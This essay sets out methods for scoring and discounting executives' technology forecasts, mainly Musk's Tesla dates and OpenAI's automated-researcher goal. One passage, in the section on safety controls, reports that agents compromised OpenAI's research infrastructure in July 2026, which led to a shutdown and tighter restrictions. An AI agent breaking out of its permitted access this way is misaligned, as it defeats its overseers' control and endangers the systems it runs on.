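The Hudson Labs list of Musk's forecasts allows a rough test of whether he is just off on timing. Of the 44 graded forecasts he made before February 2022, 8 were hits. Extending every deadline by six months would have added nine hits and raised his hit rate from 18% to 39%. Those nine concerned factories, a faster Model S, car insurance, a software subscription and a battery presentation. Extending the deadlines by a full year would have added two more, but none of his ten misses on self-driving would have become hits. "Just off on timing"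 therefore fairly describes much of Musk's record on factories and product launches, but not on self-driving.

The allowance has to apply to sceptics too. Anyone who said in July 2019 that Tesla's European factory would not open in 2021 was right by only 81 days and would lose the point under a six-month extension. Tetlock and colleagues applied a similar rule to events that nearly happened, rescoring their forecasters as if secession had succeeded in Quebec, Scotland or Kurdistan. The scores got slightly worse, and specialists still did no better than other forecasters.

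In 2018 the State of AI Report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. It graded this a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. The lead-time ratio was about four, so the forecast was right about the direction and badly wrong about the speed. The report kept the miss, arguing that a forecast must be able to be wrong about timing.

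### Choosing the statements and fixing their meaning

The safest way to sample is to take every dated statement from a fixed set of venues between two dates announced in advance. A company's quarterly earnings calls suit this well because they have transcripts and take place whether or not the company has good news. The choice of venue can change the hit rate. Of Musk's 44 graded forecasts, 28 came from earnings calls, and 6 of those were hits (21%). The other 16 came from posts, interviews and presentations, and 2 of those were hits (13%). The gap could easily be chance, but it would still let a critic or a defender pick the venue that suited them.

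Scorers should keep the speaker's exact words and record how they turned them into a date. Hudson Labs took "by summer 2020", Musk's forecast for Model Y production, to mean 22 September, the last day of summer. The first day, 20 June, is at least as natural a reading. The stated lead time is 335 days with the September date and 241 with the June one. Production began in January, so the forecast was a hit either way.

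A scorer should set the resolution criteria before looking at the outcome. Tetlock and colleagues use the clairvoyance test, in which someone who could see the future should be able to answer the question without asking what it means. Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of the code fails this test, because the clairvoyant would have to ask whose code. *2025 in AI predictions* grades it "False in the relevant sense" on the grounds that the number of lines is not a relevant metric. That may be a good criticism of the forecast, but the grader judged Amodei on something other than the share of code he forecast.

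Even careful criteria can leave disputes. Tetlock's question about nuclear weapons asked whether a country would officially declare that it had them, with at least one verifiable test explosion. People still disagreed about India, which could build them long before its 1998 tests. The researchers rescored the forecasts with India as a declared nuclear power from 1988 to 1993, and the average Brier scores stayed at 0.02 for experts and 0.03 for others. Counting a disputed stretch of the China-India border as changed worsened the 25-year scores from 0.15 to 0.17, about equally for both groups. If such changes leave the ranking of forecasters the same, the dispute doesn't matter for the comparison.

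### Restatements, goals and late arrivals

People restate forecasts mainly when the earlier date has failed, so counting every statement multiplies the misses. Counting Musk's ten failed self-driving forecasts as one claim, and merging six smaller sets of restatements about subjects such as the battery presentation and the Berlin factory, reduces the 44 claims to 28. All 8 hits remain, so the hit rate rises from 18% to 29%. The same effect appears in Keenable's two lists, where Musk accounts for 6 of the 44 statements (14%) but 1 of the 29 people (3%).

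Both counts are valid, but they measure different things. Hudson Labs counted a forecast that Musk repeated once if the deadline stayed the same and separately if it changed, which is a sensible way to record the statements. The hit rate should then count each claim once, and the slip rate should include every change of date. Merging the restatements without recording the date changes would lose the evidence that the speaker stayed confident after missing a deadline.

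A scorecard should list goals separately from predictions. Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, set a target of a billion AI agents by the end of 2025. Keenable graded it as a missed prediction while acknowledging that it was a corporate goal. A scorer can record that Salesforce fell far short without counting the miss against Benioff's calibration.

When a forecast comes true late, the scorecard should still count it as a miss but add the date it was fulfilled, to distinguish it from one that never came true. Hudson Labs grades Musk's forecast that Cybertruck production would start in late 2021 as "No" and gives 30 November 2023 as the outcome date. The delay is 699 days.

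Pending forecasts can distort a hit rate even when the scorer leaves them ungraded. The AI Prophecy Index (2025), an online ledger of 56 predictions by three writers on AI, calculates its hit rate from resolved predictions only. Suppose someone makes 20 forecasts with the same five-year deadline, and ten come true at evenly spaced times. Halfway through, five have come true and none can have failed yet, so the hit rate is 100%, although it will end at 50%. The rate should cover only forecasts whose deadlines have passed, with the number still open shown beside it. Musk's forecast that Tesla would probably build 20 million vehicles a year before 2030 is still open, though Tesla delivered only 1.64 million in 2025.

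Forecasts that were too pessimistic are easy to overlook. Keenable's 44 misses include only two, one by Brooks on the end of the deep-learning era and one by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus on chess in the 1960s. A search for expired deadlines will mostly find optimists, because "not for twenty years" has no early deadline. A scorer should therefore also start from events that did happen, such as a driverless taxi service or an AI proof of a famous conjecture, and look for people who said these events wouldn't happen so soon.

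### Near misses

In January 2020, Musk forecast that Tesla's deliveries that year should comfortably exceed 500,000. Tesla delivered 499,550. Hudson Labs graded the forecast a miss, which is correct on its wording. Under the State of AI Report's rules, it would probably be a partial hit, worth half a point, because deliveries approached the threshold without crossing it.

Strict grading leaves the judge no discretion, but it puts the 2020 miss in the same class as Musk's February 2019 forecast that Tesla would make around 500,000 cars that year. Tesla delivered 367,500 in 2019, so that forecast was 36% too high. The 2020 forecast was about 0.1% too high if he meant exactly 500,000, but "comfortably" suggests he expected more. If he had 525,000 in mind, it was 5% too high.

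A graded score should also compare the forecast's error with that of a simple baseline. A forecast of no change from 2019 would have been wrong by 132,050 cars. Musk was wrong by 450, which is 99.7% less, or by 25,450 if his forecast is read as 525,000, which is 81% less. On either reading, it was one of his better forecasts.

Giving half credit for near misses inflates everyone's score over many forecasts, because graders rarely take half a point away from forecasts that barely come true. If Tesla had delivered 500,450 cars, only 0.2% more than it did, a forecast of "more than 500,000" would have earned a full point. The inflation is greatest for people who often forecast thresholds. It is better to keep the strict verdict and print the size of the error next to it.

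### Judges, replies and self-graded forecasts

Two judges should grade each forecast separately using the same written criteria, and the scorer should report how often they agree. The raw percentage is misleading when hits are rare, because the judges will often agree by chance. If each marks 18% of forecasts as hits at random, they will agree about 70% of the time (0.18² + 0.82²). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most agreement beyond chance that was possible. If the judges agree on 90% of the forecasts, kappa is (0.90 − 0.705)/(1 − 0.705), or about 0.66, which is good but leaves some disagreements to resolve.

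The people scored should see their entries before publication. They can correct a misquotation, point to a condition the scorer left out, or supply a number they gave at the time. Keenable notes that the computer scientist Marvin Minsky disputed a magazine quotation his entry rests on. A reply should not change the criteria, though, unless the speaker can show that an audience heard a narrower meaning at the time. Tetlock and colleagues would go further and have rival camps agree beforehand on which results would change their minds and by how much, then publish whether they kept to the agreement.

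When forecasters grade themselves, a scorer can usually accept the misses they admit, because few people invent failures. So the State of AI Report's 23 misses are more trustworthy than its 33 hits and 13 partial hits, and outside judges with limited time should check the partial hits first. Even honest self-graders make mistakes. Brooks introduced two of his spaceflight predictions as correct, then conceded a few paragraphs later that one of them, tourist flights to the edge of space more than once a week by 2026, had been too optimistic.

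A claimed hit needs more checking. The scorer should grade it against the earliest public wording of the target and ask for evidence that outsiders can inspect. If the company holds all the evidence, as with OpenAI's research intern target, the entry should read "met, by its own account" and stay out of the hit rate. This avoids accusing the company of anything and stops speakers from improving their records just by announcing success.

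### Grading with language models

Checking every statement by hand takes a lot of work, and a commenter on *2025 in AI predictions* suggested a script that would collect and automatically evaluate the predictions of about a hundred prominent commentators. In a simpler version, a language model would only convert posts that predict benchmark scores into structured data, and separate software would check the predictions. Recent models seem to find explicit predictions in a text about as accurately as people do. It is less clear that they can find implied predictions, which are harder.

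The AI Prophecy Index labels its verdicts "AI-assisted editorial assessment" and tells readers to check the sources, but its guide gives no error rate. One entry marks as confirmed a prediction by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that big technology companies would reach $100 billion in yearly AI revenue by mid-2026. It cites the total cloud revenue of Microsoft, Google and Amazon, most of which had nothing to do with AI. The prediction may have come true anyway, since OpenAI and Anthropic together reached an annualised $100 billion by July, but total cloud revenue doesn't show that.

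Another assessment states that winning gold at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad required solving all six problems, but the AI systems that reached gold solved five. The index also lists as a prediction AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's view that using current models as agents is riskier than training larger ones, although that view has no date or outcome to check.

Even a modest error rate can distort the record of someone who is usually wrong. Suppose a model misgrades 10% of hits as misses and 10% of misses as hits. A speaker with a true hit rate of 18% will appear to have 24% (0.18 × 0.9 + 0.82 × 0.1), and a third of the apparent hits will be false. People should therefore check every hit that a model awards, as well as a random sample of the misses. Five errors in a sample of 100 are compatible with a true error rate from about 2% to 11%, so small samples give only a rough estimate.

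Extraction is easier to verify than grading. If the model has to return the speaker's exact words, an ordinary program can check that they appear in the transcript, which rules out invented quotations. This check can't detect missed predictions, so someone still has to read a few whole transcripts and count them.

### A template with one entry

The example entry covers Musk's January 2025 forecast for Austin. It gives the verdict under both plausible readings, because anyone who writes the criteria now already knows the outcome. Keenable also counts this forecast as a miss because the launch had safety staff in the cars.

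| Field | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Name and role at the time | Elon Musk, chief executive of Tesla |
| Date and venue | Day, event and transcript | 29 January 2025, earnings call |
| Exact words | Quotation, not paraphrase | "unsupervised Full Self-Driving as a paid service in Austin in June" |
| Type | Forecast, goal, promise or possibility | Forecast |
| Probability | The speaker's number, if any | None |
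| Deadline | Date, and how the scorer derived it | 30 June 2025, the last day of the month he named |
| Resolution criteria | What would count, in observable terms | Paying passengers ride in Austin with no Tesla employee in the car |
| Claim | Earlier dates for the same event | First Tesla robotaxi service, earlier due by the end of 2020 and then 2021 |
| Outcome | What happened, with dates | Paid rides with a monitor in the car from 22 June 2025, first rides without one on 22 January 2026 |
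| Verdict | Hit, miss or open | Miss, fulfilled 206 days late |
| Lead-time ratio | Actual time divided by stated time | 358 days / 152 days, or 2.4 |
| Other reading | Verdict if the disputed words mean something else | Hit, eight days early, if "unsupervised" only means an empty driver's seat |
| Judges | Each judge's separate verdict | Blank until two people have graded it |
| Reply | The speaker's answer, in full | Blank until Tesla answers |

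## How large a discount to apply

A track record is useful when it helps a forecaster decide how much to discount an insider's next date. The discount is how far the forecaster moves from that date towards the outside baseline. At 0% the forecaster accepts the insider's date, and at 100% the forecaster ignores it and keeps the baseline.

Missed deadlines, however many, can at most make the speaker's next date uninformative, which returns the forecaster to the baseline. They don't justify concluding that the event will never happen. The years without the event do lower the baseline, but they would have done so even if nobody had made a forecast. Anyone who decided in 2020 that Tesla would never carry passengers without a driver, because Musk kept missing his dates, was wrong by January 2026.

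Bayes' rule shows how much a statement should count. In odds form, it multiplies the baseline odds by a factor:

factor = (chance the speaker says "next year" if the event is coming) / (chance the speaker says it if the event isn't coming)

Suppose the baseline gives a 10% chance that a product arrives next year, which is odds of 1 to 9.

| Says "next year" if it is coming | Says "next year" if it isn't | Factor | Chance after "next year" | Chance after "not next year" |
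|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1 | 10% | Never says it |
| 99% | 80% | 1.2 | 12% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 30% | 3 | 25% | 1.6% |
| 90% | 9% | 10 | 53% | 1.2% |

The speaker in the top row says "next year" whether or not the product is coming, so the chance stays at 10%. If the speaker in the third row claims to be 90% sure, a forecaster who moves from 10% to 25% has applied a discount of (90 − 25)/(90 − 10), or 81%. The discount exceeds 100% only if the speaker is more likely to say "next year" when the product isn't coming than when it is. That could happen if a company promised products mainly when it was running out of money, but it is probably rare.

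Nobody knows these percentages for a real executive, so a forecaster has to estimate the discount from past cases.

### Multiplying the stated lead time

The simplest method multiplies the stated lead time by the lead-time ratios of similar past claims. Hudson Labs' record contains 18 events that Musk first forecast between February 2019 and August 2021, counting each event once and leaving out prices, sales figures and the disputed coast-to-coast drive. Fifteen have happened, with ratios from 0.4 (starting Model Y production) to 4.2 (launching car insurance). Three were still pending at the last check, with ratios of at least 1.9 for a $25,000 self-driving car, 4.18 for a car whose owner can sleep at the wheel, and 4.5 for a million robotaxis.

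A survival estimate counts each pending case for as long as anyone has observed it. Each time an event happens, the estimate multiplies the share still waiting by the fraction of the remaining cases that did not finish. Thirteen of the 18 events happened at ratios up to 1.9, leaving 5, or 28%. The $25,000 car then drops out because its final ratio is unknown, and four cases remain. When the first robotaxi service opens at 3.6, the share falls to 28% × 3/4, or 21%. The sleeping-driver case drops out next, and the insurance launch at 4.2 halves the share to 10%.

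The median ratio is therefore about 1.5, and the ratio by which 80% of events have happened is 4.2. Leaving out the three pending cases would lower the median only slightly, to 1.2, but would more than halve the more cautious 80% figure, to 1.8. The 4.2 is fragile because it depends on the insurance launch, which had a very short stated lead time.

### Estimating the chance of meeting a deadline

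A forecaster can also count only hits and misses, ignoring how late the events were. If every hit rate from 0 to 100% seems equally likely beforehand (a uniform prior), the estimated chance that the next forecast is a hit is (hits + 1)/(forecasts + 2). Musk's self-driving forecasts in the same record had 1 hit in 11, so the estimate is 2/13, or about 15%.

Ten of the eleven were misses, which may all have come from the belief that cameras and more training data would soon be enough. If they count as two misses, the estimated hit rate becomes 2/5, or 40%. Under the earlier formula for correlated errors, ten misses count as two if each pair has a correlation of about 0.44. Both estimates are very uncertain. The middle 90% of plausible hit rates runs from 3% to 34% if the ten misses are counted separately, and from 10% to 75% if they are counted as two.

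If Musk's 2027 date rests on the same belief as his earlier ones, 15% is the better guide, because that belief has repeatedly proved wrong. The grouped figure is better for a forecast about something else, such as a robot. Even 15% may be too high for self-driving, because his one correct forecast was for a software release eight days away. Without it, his record is 0 for 10 and the estimate is 8%.

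Much of the 40% comes from the uniform prior, which starts everyone at 50%. Starting at the outside baseline would be more consistent. If the baseline is 10% and counts as much as two past forecasts, the estimates are 9% without grouping and 24% with it. The starting point matters more when the misses count for less.

### Official allowances for delay

Governments face a similar problem when their departments estimate how long a project will take. *The Green Book* (2026), HM Treasury's manual for judging UK government spending proposals, requires officials to lengthen their timeframes at the outset. They should base the adjustment on their organisation's past errors, or on similar projects elsewhere, and use generic percentages only if they have no such evidence. By the same logic, an executive's own record should take priority over any general figure when setting the discount.

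The generic percentages come from the consultancy Mott MacDonald's 2002 study of large public procurement. HM Treasury's *Optimism Bias* puts software development and "leading edge" projects in one category, equipment and development, and gives an adjustment of 10% to 54% for works duration. The upper figure is the average past overrun at the stage when officials draw up an outline business case, so many projects overran by more. The lower figure is what a well-managed project should aim for by the time it awards the contract.

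Officials start at the upper figure and reduce it only as they deal with specific causes of delay, and somebody else should verify the evidence. In the guidance's example, the planners of a specialist hospital expect the works to take 28 months, and the upper adjustment of 39% for such a building raises that to 39. After they choose experienced contractors, survey the site and reuse a proven design, among other steps, the estimate falls to 36. A forecaster can likewise reduce the discount for a company when outsiders can confirm that a problem is gone, but not when a chief executive says it is. The figures are old, but HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) still takes its cost adjustment from the same guidance.

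A newer approach, reference-class forecasting, predicts how a project will go from the full range of outcomes of similar finished projects, called the reference class. The Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* traces it to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's finding that people underestimate costs and completion times. The forecaster calculates each past project's overrun and sorts the results. Someone who can accept a 20% risk of being late then adds the overrun that 80% of the projects stayed within.

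Bent Flyvbjerg, an Oxford professor who studies large projects, built the database behind the British transport figures. The Department for Transport's 2004 guidance had no percentages for duration because there was too little data. Its *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020), by the consultancy Oxford Global Projects, supplies them. It measures duration from the decision to build until the opening, so its overrun is the lead-time ratio minus one.

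| Reference class | Projects | Mean overrun | Median overrun | 80% of projects within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT, worldwide | 1,318 | 28% | 0% | 58% |
| IT, UK only | 36 | 78% | 51% | 140% |
| Rail, worldwide | 133 | 28% | 20% | 61% |
| Buildings, worldwide | 112 | 32% | 5% | 68% |

Half of the IT projects worldwide were late, compared with eight in ten of the British ones, so the choice of country matters more than the choice between IT and rail. The means leave out the most extreme 5% at each end, so they understate the effect of the worst projects. In *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think*, Flyvbjerg and Budzier found that one in six IT projects was an extreme outlier, with an average cost overrun of 200% and a schedule overrun of almost 70%.

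These allowances are probably too small for a company's technology dates. The table leaves out projects that never opened, because they have no schedule overrun, and in the Standish survey firms cancelled more than 30% of software projects. The Department for Transport's *Peer review of optimism bias research report* says the reviewers could not replicate the analysis behind the allowances because the data were confidential.

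Researchers disagree about what causes the overruns. According to TransportXtra's *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns*, Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui argue that there is little evidence for blaming deception and undue optimism, and they describe a rival school that blames changes in a project's scope. If scope is the main cause, road and rail figures may not carry over to AI. A railway often grows during planning and its date slips, whereas OpenAI kept its date and described an easier target. The discount therefore has to apply to the content of the claim as well as its date.

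### Choosing the reference class for an AI claim

The 2020 report found that reference-class forecasting beats other methods only when the past projects are similar and large enough, and there are at least 20 of them. There aren't 20 finished projects that resemble an attempt to build AGI, so a forecaster has to decide what kind of work remains.

| Remaining work | How to recognise it | Past cases | Lead-time ratio |
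|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing a product the company nearly has | People already use a working version | Tesla's first test release of its driving software, its refreshed Model S | 1.0 to 1.3 |
| Engineering with known steps | Somebody has done each step before, perhaps on a smaller scale | Tesla's Berlin factory, the Cybertruck, British IT projects | 1.1 to 1.9, and 2.4 for a cautious date |
| Solving an open problem | Nobody can list the remaining steps | Tesla's first robotaxi service, Helion's 2014 forecast of break-even | 3.6, and at least 4 so far |

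A new version of a chatbot belongs in the top row, and a data centre in the middle row. Claims about AGI or an automated researcher are harder to place. People who expect AI to keep improving with more computing power and training would call the remaining work engineering, because the method is known even if the result is not. People who think today's systems lack some ability, such as judging which research question is worth asking, would call it an open problem. Most disputes about how much to discount AI dates stem from this disagreement.

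The average overrun of 54% for projects officially classed as "leading edge" is not enough to set the discount, because it does not allow for the chance that the method fails. Officials seldom ask for money to build something that may be impossible, so the figure describes late projects that could be finished.

### Whether cars and fusion are good guides to AI

A forecaster who picks self-driving cars and fusion as the reference class because they are famous for being late has already chosen a large discount.

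Research agents also do a different kind of work from robotaxis. A robotaxi has to be safe on nearly every trip from its first day, and its operator needs depots and permits in each city. A research agent can fail often and still be useful if people can easily spot the failures. It runs in the company's own data centres, and no regulator has to approve each experiment. AI has also improved quickly on measurable tasks, often faster than outside forecasters predicted. OpenAI says its median researcher used coding agents only modestly at the start of 2026 but by mid-August was using more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices.

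But removing the human supervisor looks like the same problem in both fields. Tesla released its supervised test software in October 2020 and first carried passengers without a monitor in January 2026, more than five years later. OpenAI plans to go from an AI intern that takes direction to an automated researcher in 18 months. Its agents still need frequent correction, and it expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the main bottleneck. OpenAI is also limited by computing power.

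Safety controls can also delay an AI company, much as permits delay a taxi service. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI shut down the system that runs its training environments after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It added more restrictions on 7 August because of early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the training jobs OpenAI analysed, although other models took up about 85% of the difference. OpenAI says it will slow or stop development if it can't make a system safe enough.

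Self-driving cars are therefore a fair guide to how long it takes to remove human supervision, but a poor one to how fast AI gains new abilities under supervision. Fusion is a weaker comparison in both respects, since each attempt requires a new machine that takes years to build, while an AI company can test an idea within days.

### Statements that need less discount

Admissions of delay deserve the most trust. In the Bayes table, a speaker who says "next year" 80% of the time when it isn't true raises the forecast only from 10% to 12% by saying it. If that speaker says "not next year", the chance drops to 0.6%. Forecasters could likewise believe Helion at once when it admitted that its Microsoft plant would not reach full power in 2028. The replacement date still needs a discount, because that date may slip too.

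Musk's forecasts were also more reliable at short lead times. In the Hudson Labs record, 5 of the 11 forecasts he made six months or less ahead came true on time, compared with 3 of the 33 he made further ahead. Of the six short-range misses, four were less than five months late, and the two about self-driving ability are still pending on Hudson Labs' reading. So a forecaster could mostly accept Musk's near dates for a launch or a factory, but not his longer dates or his dates for what the cars can do.

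A bet or a contract with a penalty makes a false statement expensive, which raises the factor in Bayes' rule by an amount that depends on the stakes. The $20,000 that Kurzweil staked on his date would hardly restrain a company that could raise billions by announcing an early date. Outsiders don't know how large Helion's penalties are, or exactly what triggers them, so its contract justifies only a modest reduction in the discount.

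A precise definition stops the speaker from declaring success with something easier and lets the forecaster find a baseline for the right event, but it doesn't make the event more likely. If a company names only "AGI", the forecaster has to discount for the chance that it arrives late and the chance that the company might count something easier as AGI.

### An illustration: OpenAI's automated researcher

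OpenAI's goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028 shows how the methods work together. The numbers below are illustrative and would change under other reasonable assumptions.

The target has to be defined before choosing a discount, because OpenAI's description of it has changed. In October 2025, it was a fully autonomous system running independent projects, though MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East quotes Pachocki as saying it was "not to be confused with a human who researches AI". In June 2026, OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* said only that by March 2028 the company "may have a significant fraction of our research being done by AI systems" working with its staff. In September, Fortune described a system that could set its own research questions.

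The June version needs almost no discount. "Significant" has no agreed threshold, and OpenAI could arguably claim to have met the forecast already, so the chance that it announces success by March 2028 is probably above 80%. The calculation below uses a stricter test based on the October version. An AI system must choose a research question, work on it for several months without correction and produce a result that OpenAI's researchers use, and it must succeed in most attempts.

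The deadline is 31 March 2028, 885 days after the announcement on 28 October 2025. For lead-time ratios, the closest reference class is a set of six earlier forecasts about AI:

- Amodei's 2023 forecast of an educated-seeming chatbot came true within its window, a ratio of 1 at most.
- OpenAI met its intern goal on time by its own account, a ratio of 1.
- Hassabis said an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem might be a year and a half away, and it took about 20 months, a ratio of 1.1.
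- Amodei's forecast about AI writing 90% of code took 2.4 to 3.1 times as long as he said, counting only Anthropic.
- Musk's 2020 and 2024 forecasts of AI smarter than people are still pending, at ratios of at least 1.3 and 1.5.

Six cases are far too few by the Department for Transport's standard, and they are hand-picked. Musk's 18 Tesla events are more numerous but less similar.

| Method | Past cases | Middle date | 80% date | Chance by 31 March 2028 |
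|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead-time ratios | Six AI forecasts | Mid-2028 | 2031 to 2033 | 33% |
| Lead-time ratios | Musk's 18 Tesla events | May 2029 | January 2036 | 29% |
| Hit rate | Six AI forecasts | Not applicable | Not applicable | 20% to 38% |
| Official figures | IT projects worldwide | March 2028 | December 2029 | 50% |
| Official figures | UK IT projects | June 2029 | December 2031 | 20% |
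| Official figures | Treasury, equipment and development | June 2028 to July 2029 | Not given | Not given |

The rows depend on different assumptions. In the lead-time rows, the cautious (80%) date depends heavily on the pending cases. Without them, the 80% date from Musk's Tesla events would be March 2030 instead of 2036. The results also depend on the starting point. If we measure from September 2026, when OpenAI repeated the goal, the same ratio gives a middle date of December 2028.

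The estimated hit rate depends mostly on the prior and on whether the intern goal counts, since OpenAI graded itself on it. Two hits in six give 38% with a uniform prior. Leaving out the intern goal leaves one hit in five, which gives 29%. Also lowering the prior mean from 50% to 20% reduces the estimate to 20%.

The official figures use the overruns for the earliest planning stage and assume that the system will eventually work. If 30% of such projects fail, as in the Standish survey, the 50% becomes 35% and the 20% becomes 14%.

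The largest uncertainty is still the kind of work that remains. Suppose OpenAI has a 50% chance of being on time if the remaining steps are known engineering, as with IT projects worldwide, and an 8% chance if they include an open problem, as with Musk's self-driving forecasts. A forecaster who thinks the two cases are equally likely would give OpenAI a 29% chance of being on time. One who is 80% sure the work is known engineering would give it 42%, and one who is 80% sure it includes an open problem would give it 17%.

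The outside baseline is also a judgement. If the hazard rate is constant, the Metaculus forecasters' 25% chance of AGI by 2029 implies roughly a 9 to 12% chance by March 2028. An automated AI researcher is a narrower goal than AGI and should come earlier, so 20% seems reasonable. But those forecasters already knew about OpenAI's goal, so the baseline partly reflects the announcement it is supposed to exclude.

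A forecaster who settles on 30% can check that figure with Bayes' rule. Moving from 20% to 30% multiplies the odds by 1.7, which implies that OpenAI was 1.7 times as likely to name March 2028 if it could meet that date as if it couldn't. That is a modest factor for a company that can see its own unreleased models. But OpenAI announced the goal alongside a plan to spend $1.4 trillion on computing, and an early date helps justify that spending.

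OpenAI never gave a probability, but it hedged the date enough that 50% is a fair reading. With a baseline of 20%, lowering that to 30% is a discount of two-thirds, because it removes 20 of the 30 points between the forecast and the baseline. If OpenAI shows by mid-2027 that its agents finish most projects of several weeks without correction, and lets outsiders check some of them, the case for treating the remaining work as engineering will be much stronger and the discount should shrink.
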